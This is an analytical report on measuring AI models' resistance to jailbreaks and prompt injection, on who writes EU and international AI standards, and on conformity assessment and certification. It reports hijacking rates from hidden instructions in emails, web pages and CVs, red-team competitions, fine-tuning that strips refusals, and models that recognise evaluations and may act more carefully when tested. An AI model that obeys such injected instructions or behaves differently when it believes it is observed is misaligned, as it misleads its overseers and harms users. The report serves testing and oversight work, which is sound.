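OpenAI updated its own figures for the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an automated attacker trained by OpenAI succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time when it prompted the model directly. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

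By that measure, Luna is the hardest of the three to hijack. In the comparison that Schneier reposted a few days earlier, it was the easiest, with a hijacking rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, against 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks and budgets, so both may be accurate, but a buyer who saw only one would be too confident in ranking the models.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests measured resistance to attack in dollars. Trying all 1,500 jailbreak combinations on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per field. They tried those that worked on at least four in a second round of 24 requests, and tried the ones that passed that round on all 72 requests in the field. This screening probably missed few effective jailbreaks, because one that works 75% of the time would pass the first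 round about 97% of the time.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) then estimates how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The estimate is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that never failed, the paper gives a statistical lower bound of more than $14,000, calculated much as the upper bound on p was from the 300 clean attempts. The ratios are more informative than the amounts, since real attackers would first have to build the toolkit.

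UK AISI measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort this took for certain kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The gain was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team explains that companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and that other requests remain much easier to jailbreak. The time also varied by company, from about 30 minutes to five hours. In the same team's 2024 tests, four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried an attack five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers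 Find*.

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much worse a model does under attack. In version 0.5, testers grade the model's answers to hazardous questions, then apply widely known jailbreaks and grade it again. The difference between the two grades is the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models tested did worse under attack. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, because a model that answers every dangerous question without a jailbreak has a gap of zero. The attacks are also public, so the benchmark has the same weakness as any fixed list of attacks.

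The results of these tests go out of date quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents for $171,800 in prizes. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded. Gray Swan put the attack success rates for individual models between 1.47% and 6.49%, and every model failed at least once. The model most resistant to attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old.

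Gray Swan has since made its hijacking competition a recurring event, with new tasks each time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and mentions a further public contest against finished agent products. Repeating the contest keeps the attacks current, but a 2% rate in April is not directly comparable with a 2% rate in August because the tasks and attackers differ. To compare rounds, the organisers would have to keep some models and tasks the same.

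### What can distort the score

Someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack, and graders disagree. Timm and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human judgements of 600 answers and found 89% agreement. The grader wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes.

The grader's misses matter a great deal because a jailbreak must score at least 75% to count as universal. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%. It would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because the testers recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, a finding of no universal jailbreaks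 is less trustworthy in biology than in cyberattacks, where the grader missed 11% of the successes.

The grading may also overcount successful attacks. An answer counts as harmful if it is specific enough for a specialist to check, whether or not it is correct, so some of the answers counted as successes might have misled a would-be attacker. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026) reports that MLCommons found wider problems with such tests. Other organisations could rarely reproduce jailbreak results, labels were inconsistent, and the results would be hard to defend before a regulator. A standard could reduce these problems by specifying a single grader and requiring testers to report its error rates with every score.

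#### Published and secret test sets

Publishing a test set lets anyone check the evaluation, but the answers can then end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of its ability to exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the cases before, OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

Secret tests also have drawbacks, because a company that fails one cannot check whether it was fair, and outsiders cannot check whether the testers favoured someone. Dziemian and colleagues kept only some of their material secret. They published the software for running their tests and 95 attacks that work on one open-weight model but on no closed one. They gave everything to the British and American institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.

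Giving developers the attacks helps them repair their models, but those attacks can then no longer test the models reliably. The solution is probably to share some attacks for repairs, let only the testers see the rest, and replace the secret ones regularly.

#### Changes after the test

A test score applies only to the version of the product tested and the safeguards switched on at the time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. The biosecurity group received early access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026. With the external filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although the product refused them with its full set of safeguards on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

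Testing the product alone would have missed the weakness, and results from the first version would have been wrong for the model that OpenAI released on 17 November. The testing worked as it should, since OpenAI fixed a fault before release. But OpenAI released the model only four days after SecureBio's final report, and a certificate based on the October version would have covered a model that was not for sale.

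New releases can also undo earlier progress. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the company saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in GPT-6.2 and had to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse. A standard therefore needs to specify which changes require a new test. These should clearly include new weights and the removal of a filter.

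#### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. The earlier model already showed such signs often. The trade site Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found them in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course.

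A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real attacker. Suppose 3% of test attacks succeed, and the model resists every attack it recognises as a test. If it recognises 40% of the attacks, 5% of the rest succeed; if it recognises 90%, 30% of the rest succeed. The more often a model recognises tests, the worse the measured rate is as a guide to real attacks.

A model's ability to recognise tests is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak testing than for tests of the model's own intentions. A red-teamer who types a dangerous request into a chatbot looks much like a criminal who does the same, and a filter outside the model will block both whether or not the model notices the test. Simulated offices with invented colleagues and emails are easier to recognise as tests. Testers can make tests more realistic, as Dziemian and colleagues did by basing their coding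 tasks on records of real work. They can also attack the finished product through ordinary customer accounts, with the developer's permission.

### Can anyone defend a pass mark?

Regulators and buyers like pass marks because they have to make a decision, and China already sets numerical thresholds for some model tests. To justify a particular number, a committee would have to start from the harm a successful attack could cause.

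Suppose an employer uses the recruitment assistant to read 100,000 CVs a year, of which 1,000 contain hidden instructions. The employer can tolerate one manipulated shortlist a year because a person reviews the shortlists and can correct a mistake. The attacks' success rate must then be no higher than 0.1%, and supporting that figure would take about 3,000 test attacks with no successes. The 0.1% limit applies even if attacks tend to succeed or fail together, because the expected number of successes is still 1,000 times the average rate. However, the test supports that limit only if its attacks resemble those that applicants will use. If a better trick spread on social media in March, a test from January would no longer show that the system meets the limit.

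The reasoning works because the harm is limited and reversible, and the employer can roughly count the attempts. None of this is true of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. One success could be too many, nobody knows how many people will try, and no affordable test could support a limit low enough to be reassuring.

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks should work reliably, with the threshold set at 75% of requests. Timm and colleagues argue that a model that fails could have been better, because competitors already use defences that stop these attacks. They do not claim that a model that passes is secure. Their argument is a persuasive basis for a minimum, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI. But the 75% threshold is a weak measure of danger. A jailbreak that works on 70%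 of requests does not count, although an attacker could rephrase the other 30%. A minimum based on what competitors do would also be poor if the whole industry had poor defences.

If a standard sets a single pass mark, developers have a reason to aim just above it. They can choose easier tasks, a smaller attack budget or a grader that misses more successful attacks, so the standard has to rule out each of these. It also has to limit how often the model can refuse, as it would for an image classifier.

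Graded results avoid some of this. Testing laboratories already grade safes by how long they resist attack. One common rating means that skilled testers with tools failed to break in during 30 minutes of work. An AI model could receive one grade for resisting published attacks, a higher one for resisting a skilled team for a day, and a still higher one for resisting that team for a month when it knows the safeguards. These grades would resemble RAND's security levels for model weights. A clinic could accept a lower grade for a program that drafts letters than for one that can change prescriptions.

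Grades help only if buyers can see them. MLCommons graded three models "Very Good" and none "Excellent", but its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* doesn't name the models it tested. Developers will also aim just above the boundaries between grades, although missing a grade harms them less than failing outright.

Regulators would still have to decide which grade a product needs before anyone may sell it, while the technical committee defines each grade and how to test for it. The committee should also give every grade an expiry date. A model that resisted a skilled team for a day may fail within an hour once someone publishes a new attack, whereas a safe rated for 30 minutes will probably still hold for that long months later.

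## Who should write the standards?

A committee that writes standards for grading AI models needs members who know how models fail, and most people with that knowledge work for companies that build or sell models. Several kinds of organisation already write such standards, and each has a different weakness.

| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Openness | Independence | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
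| ISO/IEC committees | Specialists from many countries | About three years per standard | National delegates take part; readers pay for most texts | Companies supply many experts | Voluntary, used worldwide |
| JTC 21, the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | Similar, plus unions and consumer groups | First AI Act standard after three years | National delegates take part; readers usually pay | Companies supply many experts; EU officials observe | Can support EU law |
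| ETSI | Strong in networks and security | Eight months to turn a specification into a European standard | Free texts; members pay fees | Companies join directly | Can support EU law if the Commission asks |
| Government agencies | Their own scientists and testers | 18 months for NIST's framework | Usually free texts and public comment | Less tied to companies, more exposed to politics | Depends on national law and purchasing |
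| Industry and non-profit groups | Closest to new attacks | Often months | Varies | Varies | None until someone adopts the text |

ISO and IEC have two relevant committees, SC 42 for AI and SC 27 for information security. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. A company that sells in 30 countries would much rather pass one international test than 30 national ones, but an international standard may not fit a particular law. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, could not cover the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because ISO generally defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as possible harm.

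Industry and non-profit groups can respond to new attacks much faster than formal standards bodies. OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers compare experience they might not share in public. MLCommons can revise its jailbreak benchmark without a vote by national delegations, and the SL5 Task Force can do the same with its security standard. These groups are quick partly because their documents are not binding. If a government made one of them compulsory, the companies and users it affected could fairly ask why they had no say.

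### How a draft becomes a standard

A European standard that supports a law begins with a request from the Commission, which lists the legal requirements to cover. The committee opens a work item, a project with a title and scope, and assigns it to a working group. An editor drafts the text, experts send comments, and the editor proposes an answer to each. Anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider. For the combined draft on accuracy and robustness, experts could ask until 27 January 2026, and the group reviewed their requests on 28 and 30 January, according to ETUC.

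The draft then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can comment. A draft passes if enough national bodies support it and those bodies represent enough of the population. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text. If the Commission is satisfied with the published standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

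ISO/IEC drafts pass through similar stages. A draft international standard needs two-thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Each country has one vote, whatever its size.

Companies therefore have no vote of their own in these ballots, but they can influence the text while the working group is drafting it and join the national committees that decide how each country votes. A company with offices in ten countries could send experts to ten of these committees, which few consumer groups could afford.

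### JTC 21's missed dates

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked them for a full set of standards by the end of April 2025. That gave them less than two years, while ISO/IEC usually takes about three to develop a single standard. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, acknowledged in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time, but noted that Europe could adopt international ones. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this option was limited.

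In February 2025, about two months before the deadline, a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how they fitted together. The standards missed that deadline and later ones. The cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry by 27 August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, but did so only on 7 May 2026.

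In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its public enquiry to skip the formal vote.

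There are good objections to both measures. Under the first, the working groups receive the six drafts "for information and final comments", when much of the text is already settled. Choosing from people who are already active also favours those whose employers pay for their time. CEN-CENELEC replies that everyone can still comment during the enquiry. But if a draft passes and skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with those comments only in the next version. Companies would then have to build their products around a first version with known, uncorrected faults.

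The first AI Act standard to reach the enquiry was prEN 18286, on quality management. The draft drew 1,288 comments and failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. If it had narrowly passed, the committee could have published it without acting on any of the comments. Instead, the working group planned a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to consider disputed comments, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the standards shop iTeh. The failure also shows that the enquiry is a real check, because national bodies rejected a draft that the Commission urgently wanted.

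The best argument for the shortcuts was that companies would soon have to obey the law without standards to guide them. That argument is weaker now that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, by an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). JTC 21 probably has time to correct its remaining drafts and hold a formal vote on each.

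EN 18286, published in July 2026, is the first standard written to support the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, lists it as in force from 14 October. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard covers how a company works, not how well its products perform. In July, Portail Qualité still listed the standards on risk management, bias and data quality as under development. The cybersecurity standard is forecast for January 2027, just after the end-of-year target. The robustness standard will be much later, because the committee restarted work on it only in August.

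### Who is in the room

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Whether industry dominates the committee depends partly on the counting method.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, counted 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Almost a quarter of these worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Civil society made up 9% of the members. The European Commission cites a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

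Both figures could be right. Without the 24 consultants, the industry share in the first count falls from 55% to 38%. Some consultants may also have described themselves as independent in the survey. A consultant may work for a ministry one month and for an AI company the next, so neither "industry" nor "independent" is a reliable label unless the consultant names their clients.

Of the 195 people eligible for the survey, 146 responded. If barely over half of the respondents came from outside industry, and all 49 people who did not respond worked in industry, outsiders would make up about 38% of those eligible. That is an extreme case, but ETUC also warns that the results may not be representative.

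The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs its expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify giving them a majority. People who depend on an AI system without buying it, such as patients and job applicants, also have a lot to lose from a weak standard.

These people do have some representation. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that speak for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, which covers all their standards work, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every JTC 21 working group and contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).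 But the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such groups to take part.

Even an accurate count of committee seats would not show who influenced a particular rule. To judge whether a vendor had weakened a robustness test, an outsider would need to know who proposed the change and who that person worked for.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make the committees more balanced.

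The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked how this fitted with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU Court of Justice said the Commission must monitor the work in detail. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that duty but said the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they advise on the law but do not draft or vote.

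The Commission also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the participating organisations, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. In their reply, they pointed to a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. These help people follow a draft's progress, but they don't show who argued for which change.

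Corporate Europe Observatory suggested rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but publishing them would let an engineer from Microsoft keep a seat on the committee while the public knew who employed them. Publishing detailed minutes is harder to justify, since companies might share less about their products' weaknesses if competitors could read what they said.

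The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to act. Publishing affiliations would be a good first step, because it would take little effort and answer the simplest part of the complaint.

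### Who can read the standards

Many standards bodies fund their work partly by selling their standards. This is awkward when a standard has legal effects, because people may have to buy it to find out how to comply with the law.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the Commission's refusal to give them four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that such standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards of this kind.

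But the Commission says that the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. It adds that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

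A patients' group that wants a stricter limit on missed cancers needs to read the draft during the enquiry, while the committee can still change it. Under the Commission's reading, the group has a right to the text only after the limit is fixed. Until then, it may have to pay for it, as it would for DIN's copy of the cybersecurity draft.

ETSI's standards are free, but it charges its members fees, which may make it more dependent on companies. NIST's standards are free because taxpayers fund the agency. If a government wants to use standards as law, public funding seems fairest, since those standards will affect the public.

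### Which choices are technical?

Openness would not settle whether these committees should be making all the decisions in a standard. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy for decisions about fundamental rights. Robustness sounds more technical than rights, but most of the main choices in a robustness standard have a technical part and a part that depends on values:

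| Choice | Technical question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to test | How do images from different machines vary? | Can the standard ignore a machine that few patients depend on? |
| Attacks to test | Which methods find the most failures? | How strong an attacker should the product withstand? |
| Sample size | How many scans give a certain level of confidence? | Who should bear the risk if the result is unclear? |
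| Tolerated error | How low can current methods bring it? | How much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits? |

Suppose an AI model will read the scans of 1,000 women with cancer, 900 scanned on a common machine and 100 on a rare one. At the first setting, it catches 90% of the cancers on the common machine and 70% on the rare one, or 880 in total. At the second, it catches 88% and 80%, or 872 in total. The second setting catches ten more cancers among women scanned on the rare machine, but eight fewer overall. Engineers can measure these results, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge which setting is fairer.

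Statistical rules can hide similar choices. Suppose a standard allows accuracy to drop by five points on a new machine, and a test finds a drop of four points with a margin of error of three, so the true drop is probably between one and seven. A rule that favors the vendor would fail the product only if the test clearly showed a drop of more than five points, so this product would pass. A rule that favors the patient would pass the product only if the test clearly showed a drop of less than five, so it would fail.

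The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards makes a committee's job harder. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices but should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can't do both for the Act's "appropriate level" of robustness, because setting a number interprets the law and omitting one leaves the choice to the vendor.

As with grades for resistance to jailbreaks, it would be better for a technical committee to define the tests and a regulator to set the limit. The committee could include company experts, as long as it discloses who employs them, and would report what each possible limit would mean for patients and vendors. Industry and non-profit groups could supply new attacks for the tests, as long as someone independent decides which to use. The committee would still have some influence over the limit by choosing which options to present,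 but outsiders could see the trade-off and argue about it.

The AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. National governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard, but only after it has been cited in the Official Journal. For now, the committees will probably continue to decide how much error to accept or, where they set no limit, leave that decision to vendors.

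## Who checks compliance, and does certification work?

Someone has to check whether a product or organisation meets a standard or legal requirement. Lawyers call this procedure *conformity assessment*. The developer can do it alone, or an auditor, a testing laboratory or a government agency can do it.

### Who can check, and what they need to see

A developer that checks its own product has full access to it but also wants it to pass. For many ordinary goods, European law accepts a company's own declaration that its product complies, and relies on penalties and later inspections to deter false declarations.

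An independent auditor compares a company's records and practices with a standard by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling their work. For the recruitment assistant, an auditor could confirm that the company tried 200 doctored CVs and recorded four successful attacks, but would not normally repeat the attacks. An accredited laboratory would run its own attacks. Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked that the laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests.

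Government testers, such as UK AISI, may know more about foreign attackers and don't depend on fees from developers. But developers have mostly given them access voluntarily, so testers who want to keep that access have a reason to soften their criticism.

What any of these checkers can establish depends on their access:

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer planned and recorded the required steps | Whether the records are true and the measures work |
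| The customer interface | How often the tester's attacks succeed against the finished product | How the model behaves without its filters |
| Weights | Whether the file is the tested version, and what it does once someone removes the safeguards | How well the company guards the file |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | Whatever they choose not to mention |
| Buildings and networks | Whether locks, access controls and limits on outgoing data work | How the model responds to an attack |

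An assessor can measure how often jailbreaks work on a chatbot without visiting a data centre, but a claim to meet RAND's SL3 means little unless someone has inspected the network and questioned the staff. The choice of test data also affects which faults an assessor finds. A laboratory that used the mammography vendor's own images would have had few from Philips machines and could have missed the same problem. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from an association of medical-device assessors, says that assessors will need access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, to independent data for additional tests.

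EU law treats access to a model's weights as a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the part of the AI Act on outside assessment, an assessor can demand more evidence from the developer and must run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable method has failed. This reduces the risk of exposing trade secrets and of creating extra copies that could be stolen. An assessor could avoid both risks by examining the weights on the developer's premises, so the restriction seems stricter than it needs to be.

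### Which systems companies may assess themselves

Under the EU AI Act, the outside assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has found competent and reported to the European Commission. Most of the high-risk uses the Act lists don't need one. *Article 43*, which the Commission publishes online, lets providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The company that sells the recruitment assistant can therefore approve it without outside review, whether or not it follows a European standard.

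Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* divides that self-assessment into three steps. The provider checks its quality-management system, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design and development process is consistent with that documentation. The documentation should include the tests, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to repeat them.

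Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied the European standards, or the Commission's own specifications, for the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body to assess the system. Work on the robustness standard has barely begun, so if the rules applied today, a face-recognition company could not choose self-assessment. The standards committee's delays therefore create more work for notified bodies.

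AI in regulated products is assessed under the rules for the product. Software that reads medical scans will usually need an outside assessor, called a notified body, because European medical-device law normally requires one for diagnostic software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds an assessment of the provider's quality-management system to this procedure. It also clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow standards assess themselves, they can do so as long as they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

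The Commission itself is responsible for checking systems before sale if its AI Office supervises them and they require third-party assessment. It can also extend compulsory outside assessment to recruitment and the other self-assessed areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. This order makes sense only if someone collects evidence on how self-assessed systems perform.

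### Certificates for companies and for products

A company can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but buyers can't learn anything from it about the product they are considering. The auditor checks how the company manages AI, for example whether managers have assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and corrected earlier failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the AI knowledge their auditors need. It should make the audits more consistent, but they still don't test models.

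ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company choose its measures from a list, provided it gives reasons. Adam Leon Smith notes that the European quality-management standard may not leave such choices to the provider. But that standard is also about the company, and it uses "quality" to mean compliance with the Act.

Evidence from ordinary cybersecurity suggests the difference matters. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, surveyed 53 organisations that held certification to ISO 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, but not the more technical Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and ISO 27001 doesn't require exactly those controls, but the controls include basics such as firewalls and software updates.

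In a much worse case, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system. The company's founder admitted that staff hid the silicone before inspections, which the inspectors announced in advance. An unannounced visit, or a laboratory analysis of an implant bought from a hospital, might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

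A product certificate should therefore name the version, the configuration, the tests and the results. For AI security, the closest European equivalent may be ETSI TS 104 216, the companion to EN 304 223. ETSI describes it as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against that standard's provisions. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov.

ETSI's older specification for connected consumer devices, TS 103 701, illustrates how such a document can work. The manufacturer states which provisions it claims to meet and how. The assessor checks whether the described design would satisfy each provision, then tests whether the device matches the description. Under the same method, an assessor checking the rule on cryptographic hashes would first check that the developer's process publishes a hash for every shared component, then download a component and verify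 its hash.

The method would also work well for permissions and logs. It will give consistent verdicts on the vague duty to "withstand" attacks only if the specification defines how hard testers should attack and how many failures are acceptable.

### Certified in March, changed by May

Suppose a laboratory certifies the recruitment assistant in March. In April, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on past hiring decisions, and in May it gives the assistant access to staff calendars and the payroll system. The company's website still shows the March certificate, which predates both changes.

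| Evidence from March | After April's fine-tuning | After May's new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the company's management | Still valid | Still valid |
| Fingerprint of the model file | No longer matches | No longer matches |
| Accuracy on ordinary CVs | Needs a new test | Probably unchanged since April |
| Success rate of hidden instructions | Needs a new test | Needs tests of the new actions |
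| Review of permissions | Still valid | Out of date |

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards, even when no one intends it to. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to remove its refusals. Training on harmless data also weakened them, though less. Newer models may resist this better, but a company can't assume so without testing.

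Adding the new tools may be the more dangerous change, even though it doesn't alter the model's weights. In March, an applicant's hidden instruction could at worst distort a shortlist or trigger an improper email, but in May the same instruction might reveal salaries.

ETSI's requirements fit this problem badly. Developers and operators must ("shall") reconsider threats when they add or update a setting or configuration option, which arguably covers the payroll connection. But the standard only recommends ("should") that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. A company could therefore meet the standard in May by revising its risk assessment, without running any test attacks on the new system. The standard does require that users be told about a model update in advance.

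The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the March documents described the April fine-tuning and its effects, the company may not need a new assessment. The Act makes an explicit exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance. The payroll access probably requires a new assessment if nobody had planned it. For a recruitment tool, though, the provider decides whether a new assessment is needed and then carries it out itself.

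Repeating the whole procedure after every change would be unworkable for a company that updates its product each week. A better rule would match the test to the change:

- New weights should trigger an automatic repeat of the accuracy and attack tests. If any result worsens by more than an agreed margin, the certificate should lapse until a person has investigated.
- A new tool, data source or permission should trigger attacks aimed at the harm it makes possible.
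- A weaker filter should trigger tests of both the product and the model behind it.
- A newly published attack should trigger a test even if the developer has changed nothing.

The certificate should also show the model's fingerprint and list its tools, so that a buyer can check whether the certificate still describes the product on sale. If a company offers the model only over the internet, the laboratory would have to confirm the fingerprint, because customers never see the model file.

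### Cyber Essentials and the problem of careful firms

Britain launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common, unsophisticated attacks from the internet. It requires firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment that an outside assessor reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations obtained the basic certificate, and 9,905 of them also held Plus.

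The most striking result for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a later figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister responsible treated the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works.

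The figure is encouraging, but it can't prove that certification prevents claims, because certified firms may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and certification changes neither. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rate will be 1.4% for certified firms and 4.2% for the others, a difference of two-thirds that comes entirely from which firms were certified.

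The insurance may add to the difference. Eligible firms with a turnover below £20 million get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Some have better cover elsewhere and would have little reason to use the free policy. Firms that paid for the same cover may have bought it because they expected to need it.

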